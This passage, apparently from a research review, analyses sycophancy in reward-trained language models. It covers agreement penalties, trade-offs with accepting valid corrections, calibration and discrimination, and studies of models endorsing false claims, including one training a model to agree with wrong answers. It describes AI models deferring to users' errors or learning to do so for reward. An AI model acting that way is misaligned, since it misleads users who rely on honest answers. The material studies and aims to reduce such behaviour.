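The paper's remedy is to subtract a penalty, λ, from the reward whenever a response agrees with a false belief. It derives the smallest penalty that keeps agreement from rising above its level in the starting model:

λ = β log(m₁/m₀), or zero if m₁ is no larger than m₀.

Of all policies that meet this limit, the resulting one is closest in KL divergence to the policy that training would otherwise produce.

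Stopping a rise is a modest goal. In the running example, suppose C is wrong, the starting model answers C 40% of the time, α is 0.5 and β is 1. The table shows how often the trained model would answer C:

| Share of the other answers that are correct | Binary reward | With the credit | With the credit and the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 33% | 45% | 40% |
| 50% | 26% | 37% | 37% |

In the first row, a penalty of about 0.20 returns C to its starting level, but the binary reward would have reduced C below that level. In the second row, the penalty is zero because C falls even with the credit, which only slows the decline. The method prevents training from adding sycophancy, but it can leave in place the starting model's sycophancy and some of the credit for it.

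The paper did not test the minimal penalty in training. It cites earlier work by Papadatos and Freedman, who reduced sycophancy by subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward when selecting among sampled responses. Any such penalty needs a reliable detector of agreement, and agreement is hard to detect when a response only implies it. A model in training may also learn to agree in ways that the detector misses.

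### What a penalty can cost users who are right

The derived penalty applies only to prompts that contain a false belief, so the developer has to know which beliefs are false. A simpler version penalizes all agreement. If the developer sets this penalty equal to α to cancel the credit, agreeing with a wrong suggestion earns 0, but agreeing with a right one earns only 1 − α. At α = 0.5, agreeing earns q/2 on average. If q is 0.6 and p is 0.35, the model would earn 0.30 by agreeing and 0.35 by contradicting a user it thinks is probably right.

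Other ways of discouraging agreement have had similar drawbacks. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* describes training Llama-3.1-8B on pairs of better and worse responses to teach it to keep correct answers when users objected without giving evidence. On a fact-checking dataset, the share of correct answers that the model abandoned fell by 32.9 percentage points. But the share of wrong answers that it corrected after seeing evidence fell by 53.7 points, or 48.9 when the user presented the evidence as their own claim.

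Adding examples of justified corrections to the training prevented this loss. The share of wrong answers that the model corrected rose by 0.9 points, or by 9.7 points when the user presented the evidence, and the share of correct answers it abandoned still fell by 26.4 points. Across four models and four datasets, however, the combined training improved both behaviors in only 9 of 16 cases. In *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories*, models fine-tuned to resist users rejected most valid corrections, while models trained with the paper's reinforcement learning method accepted 65% to 80% of them.

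Commercial models show a similar trade-off. Shapira and colleagues gave models suggestions that always contradicted their first answer and were right on half the questions. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and a reliable source's 27% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 5, the rates were 78% and 98%. Opus 5 looks much less sycophantic, but it also rejected most suggestions from reliable sources. Instructions against sycophancy that mentioned only the user made models less likely to adopt suggestions from both users and reliable sources.

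Deferring to users and accepting corrections from credible sources may depend on some of the same weights. In two smaller open models, Shapira and colleagues set 1,000 of the billions of weights to zero, choosing ones that supported deference to users. The models then made fewer corrections in response to credible sources as well, although their general abilities remained largely intact.

Sycophancy and self-correction may be less closely linked when a model has more room to reason. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) found that when replies were too short for models to finish reasoning, suppressing sycophancy also suppressed self-correction. When models had enough room, the two behaviors could be separated, and users' objections produced more self-correction than sycophancy. A test that allows only a short answer could therefore make the trade-off between reducing sycophancy and preserving self-correction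 look worse than it would be in normal use.

### Scoring pressure and evidence separately

In *Pressure, What Pressure?*, Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026) built a more selective reward, intended to discourage a model from yielding to pressure while encouraging it to respond to evidence. For each question, they wrote two passages of evidence supporting opposite positions. A user then asserted one of the positions, speaking as an ordinary person, an expert or a leading authority such as a Nobel laureate.

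The reward compares the model's response with its earlier answer to the same question and passage without the user's remark. A separate model judges whether one text implies or contradicts another, and its judgments determine five terms:

- pressure resistance, for not contradicting the earlier answer;
- context fidelity, for giving a response that the earlier answer implies;
- position consistency, for taking the position that the passage supports when it conflicts with the user's;
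- a penalty for hedging or agreeing with the user's opinion;
- factual correctness, used only for mathematics and physics.

A model can't earn the reward for resistance by taking the same position every time, because the earlier answer changes with the passage. Mohsin and colleagues first fine-tuned each model on the answers it gave without pressure, then trained it with GRPO.

The training also helped on SycophancyEval, a test in which users suggest wrong answers to factual questions, even though the training data contained no prompts of this form. Five models followed the suggestion about 16 to 17 percentage points less often after training. For Llama-3.1-8B, the rate fell from 71.5% to 55.0%. The trained models still followed the wrong suggestion 53% to 64% of the time.

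Removing terms one at a time from the reward for Llama-3.1 suggested that they had different effects. Without the pressure term, the model's pressure score, which measures how much its position changes under pressure (lower is better), rose from 0.031 to 0.155, while its context score barely changed. Without the context term, the context score fell by about half and the pressure score rose only to 0.048. However, the full reward did not improve Llama-3.1's resistance to pressure on factual questions, where the pressure score was 0.030 for the original model and 0.031 after training.

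The results for evidence are harder to interpret. In the main text, the researchers treat a high context score as faithful use of the passage. But when they checked the measure on artificial responses, those that always agreed with the user scored 0.75 and those that ignored pressure scored 0.001. In the appendix, they accordingly interpret a high score as a sign that the model is ignoring the passage. The increase from 0.09 to 0.18 they report for Llama-3.1 is therefore weak evidence that the model used the passages better.

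The reward also treats every claim of expertise as pressure. On a four-option question, the opinion of an expert who is right 70% of the time should multiply the odds of the suggested answer by seven. A model that answers as it would have without that opinion loses this information. The penalty for agreement also applies when the passage supports the user. This did no visible harm in the researchers' test on opinion questions, where Llama-3.1 kept its position in 94.1% of such cases before training and 97.3% after. Their SycophancyEval results cover only wrong suggestions, so they don't show whether the models also became less willing to accept correct ones.

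## What happens when the model misjudges its own accuracy

The calculations so far mostly assume that the model's estimates of its own accuracy are correct. Real models can be poorly calibrated, for example by assigning 80% confidence to answers that are right only 60% of the time. They can also have poor discrimination, which means their confidence is about the same for right and wrong answers. Training on rewards can make up for poor calibration on the kinds of question it covers, but it can't make up for poor discrimination by moving a cutoff.

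### How rewards correct for overconfidence

Suppose a model knows that the user's suggestion is wrong, and repeating it earns α = 0.7. On some questions, the model has 0.8 confidence in its own answer but is right only 60% of the time. Its own answers earn 0.6 on average, less than the 0.7 for repeating the suggestion, so training makes deference more likely. If the model's confidence were accurate, its own answers would earn 0.8 on average, and training would favor them instead.

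The model can learn to defer when its confidence is 0.8 without discovering that 0.8 is too high. If accuracy rises with confidence, the best cutoff is the confidence at which the model's own answers are actually right 70% of the time. When the suggestion might be right, the best cutoff is the confidence at which actual accuracy equals α + (1 − α)q, where q is now how often such suggestions turn out to be right. He and colleagues likewise used the true probability that an answer is correct to derive the best rule for abstaining, and they warn that a trained model's uncertainty may not match that probability.

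The table shows an overconfident model with four equally common groups of questions, again with α at 0.7:

| Confidence | Actual accuracy | Choice if confidence is taken at face value | Choice that earns most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 45% | Suggested answer | Suggested answer |
| 0.80 | 60% | Own answer | Suggested answer |
| 0.90 | 75% | Own answer | Own answer |
| 0.99 | 95% | Own answer | Own answer |

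Moving the cutoff from 0.7 to somewhere between 0.8 and 0.9 raises the average reward from 0.750 to 0.775. It also lowers accuracy from 57.5% to 42.5%, because the model now repeats a wrong answer on the second group.

Terven and colleagues found a similar correction when they trained a model to abstain if its confidence was below a stated target t, using the rewards 1 − t, −t and 0 described earlier. The model became much more cautious, even though the reward did not score its stated confidence. They tested it on 2,000 trivia questions with targets of 0.65 and 0.85. Before training, it answered 79.4% of the questions and got 42.9% of those answers wrong, more than either target allows. After training with rewards that varied with the target, it answered 27.6% and got 22.1% of them wrong. Its average score rose from −0.141 to 0.009.

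### Why a new cutoff can't fix poor discrimination

Suppose a model's own answers are right 90% of the time on half the questions and 30% on the other half, but it has the same confidence in all of them. A cutoff can't separate the two halves, so the model has to give its own answer every time or defer every time. The table compares it with a model that can tell the halves apart, when both know that the suggestion is wrong:

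| α | Can tell the halves apart | Can't tell them apart |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Reward 0.70, accuracy 45% | Reward 0.60, accuracy 60% |
| 0.7 | Reward 0.80, accuracy 45% | Reward 0.70, accuracy 0% |

Poor discrimination always lowers the reward here, but its effect on honesty depends on the size of the credit. The model earns the most reward by giving its own answer to every question at α = 0.5, but by deferring on every question at α = 0.7, including those it would get right 90% of the time.

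Terven and colleagues also tested whether recalibration alone could improve decisions about when to answer. They asked the original model whether each of its answers was true, and measured its confidence by how strongly it favored the word "True" over "False". They then used 500 other questions to adjust these confidence scores to match the model's actual accuracy. Finally, they tested the selector, the separate trained copy of the model described earlier. Each method showed an answer only if its confidence was above the target.

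| Source of confidence | Brier score | AUROC | Questions answered | Wrong among those answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.314 | 0.779 | 71.0% | 35.7% |
| Original model, recalibrated | 0.189 | 0.779 | 20.2% | 23.0% |
| Selector, recalibrated | 0.154 | 0.852 | 30.9% | 14.5% |

Recalibration greatly improved the Brier score. It left the AUROC unchanged because it kept the answers in the same order. Its limits were clearest at the target of 0.85, where the recalibrated model showed its answers to only two of the 2,000 questions. At that target, the selector answered 20.9% of the questions, and 11.3% of those answers were wrong. Using the same 8,000 labelled examples to adjust the original model's confidence barely changed the results, so the selector's advantage didn't come just from having more training data. The selector had learned to use information about the questions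 and answers that the original score did not capture.

*System Switch* (Bailo, 2026) found that discrimination also matters when a model can pass difficult decisions to a stronger one. The study used small, fast models that choose commands in the video game Doom, such as attacking an enemy or opening a door. A rule-based program determined the correct command for 600 test questions taken from 42 games. Each small model passed on the 30% of decisions it was least confident about to a larger reasoning model, which was right 69% of the time when it answered every question. The last column compares this with passing on the same number of decisions at random.

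| Small model | Accuracy alone | AUROC | Accuracy after handing over 30% | Gain over random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laya, base version | 56% | 0.89 | 75% | 15 points |
| Laya, typed-decisions version | 59% | 0.77 | 67% | 5 points |
| Kev 9B | 60% | 0.61 | 62% | −1 point |
| Strands Decider | 59% | 0.60 | 60% | −2 points |

The four models were about equally accurate on their own, but only the two Laya models gained from using confidence to choose which decisions to hand over. The small losses for the other two are consistent with no effect. Good calibration didn't guarantee good discrimination. Among the models with no training on the task, the two best calibrated had AUROCs of only 0.68 and 0.70.

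Bailo had chosen the base version of Laya using the same questions that measured its gain, which could exaggerate the result. With the model and the share of decisions to hand over chosen using half the games, the gain on the other half was still 13 points. It fell to 8 points when the options appeared in random order, because the models' confidence depended partly on the order. Across nine models and both orders, the rank correlation between AUROC and the gain was 0.87.

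The base version's confidence was also less informative than its overall AUROC suggests. The model was right on 98% of the questions about fighting and on none of those about leaving the level, and its confidence mostly reflected this difference. Among questions with the same correct type of command, its AUROC was only 0.52. A model can therefore have a high AUROC because its confidence is lower on the kinds of question it usually gets wrong, even if its confidence doesn't separate right from wrong answers within each kind.

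### Why underconfidence can do more harm than overconfidence

Until training corrects the cutoff, it matters whether the model is overconfident or underconfident. Suppose α is 0.5 and the model knows that the suggestion is wrong. If its own answer has a 40% chance of being right but the model estimates 60%, it gives its own answer. This earns 0.4 on average, less than the 0.5 for deferring, but the overconfidence helps the user, who gets an honest answer that may be right instead of one the model knows is wrong.

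If the model's answer has a 60% chance of being right but its confidence is only 0.4, the model defers. It earns 0.5 when its own answer would have earned 0.6 on average, and the user gets an answer that is certainly wrong. Underconfidence therefore reduces accuracy as well as reward, whereas overconfidence reduces only reward.

Overconfidence protects a model from bad suggestions partly by making it undervalue all suggestions, including good ones. Suppose the model's own answer has a 40% chance of being right and the user's suggestion 50%, but the model puts these chances at 70% and 30%. Agreeing then appears to earn only 0.65, so the model will reject the suggestion and give the answer it believes is more likely to be right, even though the suggestion actually is.

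Training should also correct overconfidence more easily than underconfidence. An overconfident model keeps giving its own answers, so its rewards reflect how often those answers are right. If an underconfident model nearly always defers to the suggested answer, GRPO has few of the model's own answers to compare with it.

Improving the calibration of an overconfident model without removing the partial credit may therefore make the model less honest. In the example with four groups of questions, a well-calibrated model would defer on the second group, where its own answers are right 60% of the time.

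### New kinds of question

A cutoff that corrects for miscalibration on the training questions may be wrong for other questions. Suppose the model with four groups of questions has learned to defer at 0.8 confidence, because its answers at that level are right only 60% of the time. On a new subject its confidence might be accurate, so that its answers at 0.8 are right 80% of the time. With the same cutoff it will still defer, even though its own answers would earn 0.8 on average and the suggested ones only 0.7.

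Terven and colleagues saw a recalibrated cutoff fail in the opposite direction. They adjusted the original model's confidence on TriviaQA, a trivia dataset, then applied the same adjustment to NQ-Open, a set of questions people had typed into a search engine. With a target of 0.65, no more than 35% of the answers should have been wrong. On TriviaQA, 23.0% were wrong, but on NQ-Open, 63.2% were.

The selector separated right answers from wrong ones about as well on NQ-Open (AUROC 0.787) as the original model had on TriviaQA. But 45.7% of the answers it showed at the same target were wrong, and its average score across both targets was −0.012. Always answering "I don't know" would have scored 0, so the selector was showing answers it should have withheld.

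Some of these error rates are too high because the automatic grader rejected correct answers with unexpected wording. A human reviewer, assisted by ChatGPT, checked 62 responses that the grader had marked wrong in the two datasets, and judged 40 of them correct. The 62 responses were not a simple random sample, so the proportion can't be applied to the whole test. After the corrections, the selector's average score on NQ-Open was −0.004, too close to zero to show that it did worse than always abstaining.

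### Targets stated in the prompt

A model trained with one fixed penalty for mistakes has to learn only one cutoff. If the prompt can state any target accuracy, the model has to learn where its accuracy reaches 60%, 75%, 90% and every other level a user might request. A cutoff learned at one level can't correct an error at another.

The models that Terven and colleagues trained by reinforcement learning became more cautious, but they hardly responded to changes in the target. On a fixed set of 200 trivia questions, raising the target from 0.60 to 0.95 reduced the share of questions answered from 29.8% to 24.5%. The error rate among those answers fell only from 26.8% to 24.5%, although the higher target allows 5%. In a control experiment, the prompts stated different targets but the reward always used 0.75. The control models responded to a change in the stated target about as much as the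 others, so there is no sign that varying the reward taught models to follow the target.

This happened even though the researchers didn't divide rewards by the group's standard deviation, a step that had stopped earlier models from following targets. A problem remains when a model answers in every sample of a group. A higher target then lowers every reward by the same amount, and the change disappears when GRPO subtracts the average. Only groups that contain both answers and abstentions can teach the model how the target should affect its choice. Training was also short, with 504 questions and 252 updates per run.

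He and colleagues trained models that did learn to follow the target, using five passes over 30,000 questions. On two sets of competition mathematics problems, a model's accuracy on the questions it answered generally met or exceeded the target, even when they changed the target by only 0.01. This held for targets up to 0.95, although the highest target in training was 0.90.

The ability to follow new targets did not carry over to every new kind of question. The training data consisted of mathematics problems and HotpotQA questions that came with source paragraphs. On HotpotQA, the 4-billion-parameter model fell short of its targets by an average of 1 percentage point. On SimpleQA-Verified, which asks about obscure facts, it fell short by 38 points, almost as much as the 38.9 points for a model trained only with a binary reward. The 30-billion-parameter model did little better, at 36.8 points.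 The smaller model gets only about 5% of these questions right when it has to answer them all, so it would have to abstain on nearly every one to meet a high target.

### When people rely on the stated number

A learned cutoff also doesn't help a user who relies on the model's stated confidence, because a reward based only on the answer doesn't correct it. If the model states 80% for answers that are right 60% of the time, a user who accepts anything above 75% will accept these answers, and 40% of them will be wrong.

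Tan and colleagues arranged the rewards that can't be gamed in a range from an overconfident to an underconfident end. The rewards differ in how much a model loses by overstating or understating its confidence. For an answer with a 70% chance of being right, the formulas give these losses in expected reward:

| Reward | Loss from stating 50% | Loss from stating 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Binary | 0 | 0 |
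| Overconfidence-1000 | 0.006 | 0.004 |
| Overconfidence-4 | 0.024 | 0.018 |
| RLCR | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| Underconfidence-4 | 0.049 | 0.081 |
| Brier-log hybrid | 0.047 | 0.130 |

The overconfidence rewards penalize a model less for overstating its confidence than for understating it by the same amount, and the underconfidence rewards do the opposite. The number in a reward's name sets the size of this difference. A model that could always state the exact probability that its answer is correct would do equally well with any reward that scores confidence. The difference matters when a model can't learn to do this, perhaps because it is small or training is difficult. A developer could then choose a reward that favors the less harmful error, such as underconfidence when a system acts on any answer whose stated confidence is above a threshold.

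In the training runs described earlier, and in further runs with Qwen 3 and Gemma 4, the binary reward produced the most overconfident models. Average overconfidence tended to fall as the rewards moved toward the underconfident end of the range, and RLCR and the Brier-log hybrid produced well-calibrated models. The exception was Qwen 3 on DeepMath-103K, where many invalidly formatted responses reduced accuracy and distorted the comparison.

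The lean may not explain the whole trend. Overconfidence-1000 penalizes the errors in the table, in either direction, only about a tenth to a seventh as much as RLCR does. Models that start out overconfident might therefore stay that way because this reward does little to correct them.

### Confidence when a model accepts a false claim

Stated confidence would be most useful here if it fell whenever a model went along with a user's mistake. Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev (2026), in *BrokenMath*, tested this with 501 problems from 2025 mathematics competitions. They turned each problem into a plausible but false statement and asked models to prove it. They counted a response as sycophantic if it missed the flaw and offered a proof.

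All eleven models were often sycophantic, with rates from 28.5% for GPT-5 to 70.1% for DeepSeek-V3.1. On problems that normally require a proof, most models were more sycophantic when they had failed to solve the original version. GPT-5's rate was 20.8% on problems it had solved and 47.2% on those it hadn't. For Grok 4 and GPT-OSS-120B, the difference was less than four points. The overall pattern is consistent with models deferring when they are unlikely to succeed, but a model that can't solve a problem is also less likely to notice that the statement is false.

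When the researchers asked five of the models to state their confidence, the results pointed in different directions:

| Model | Stated confidence in sycophantic responses |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-235B | Higher than in other responses |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 and o4-mini | Usually lower |
| GPT-OSS-120B | About the same |

A rule that accepted only confident responses would help with DeepSeek-V3.1, make no difference for GPT-OSS-120B and favor false proofs from the two Qwen models. Recalibrating the confidence scores without changing their order wouldn't solve this. Even where confidence was informative, the AUROC for detecting sycophantic responses was at most 0.75, so a strict filter would also discard many good responses.

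Petrov and colleagues also sampled 16 responses to each problem from the Qwen models and kept the one with the lowest confidence. This reduced sycophancy by 6.4 percentage points in Qwen3-235B, while the other selections they tried had little effect or made it worse. In Qwen3-4B, stated confidence was higher in sycophantic responses, but the probabilities of the words were slightly higher on average in responses that were not sycophantic. These probabilities were even less useful than stated confidence for identifying sycophantic responses.

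These results come from finished models, so they can't show whether rewards for agreement caused the misplaced confidence. Sahoo (2026) tested this more directly in *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, using GRPO to train Qwen3-8B on trivia questions for which the user proposed a wrong answer. The model received a reward of 1 for agreeing, −1 for contradicting the user and 0.2 for doing neither, plus up to 0.5 for confident words such as "definitely". This is a much stronger incentive to give wrong answers than partial credit is, because agreeing with a mistake earned the highest reward.

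Sahoo measured the model's calibration after 750 training steps, using 1,000 multiple-choice questions from five school and ethics subjects. The model's confidence was the probability it gave to its chosen option. A control model was trained on correct answers to the same trivia questions as the first model.

| Model | Average gap between confidence and accuracy | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.097 | 55.6% |
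| Trained on correct answers | 0.099 | 53.9% |
| Rewarded for agreeing with wrong answers | 0.103 | 54.9% |

The differences are not statistically reliable. If the training had no effect on calibration, chance alone would produce differences at least this large about 38% of the time in the comparison with the original model and 41% of the time in the comparison with the control. Sahoo estimates that detecting a change of 0.006 would take roughly 5,000 to 10,000 test questions. Despite the paper's title, Sahoo did not find a collapse in calibration.

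The experiment doesn't rule out an effect on calibration either. At first, the model still corrected the user in two of three sample responses despite the training, and the main evidence that its behavior changed is a small rise in the training loss. In addition, the calibration test measured the probabilities of answer options, while the bonus rewarded confident wording. A model could learn to sound more certain without changing those probabilities, and the test would not detect the change.
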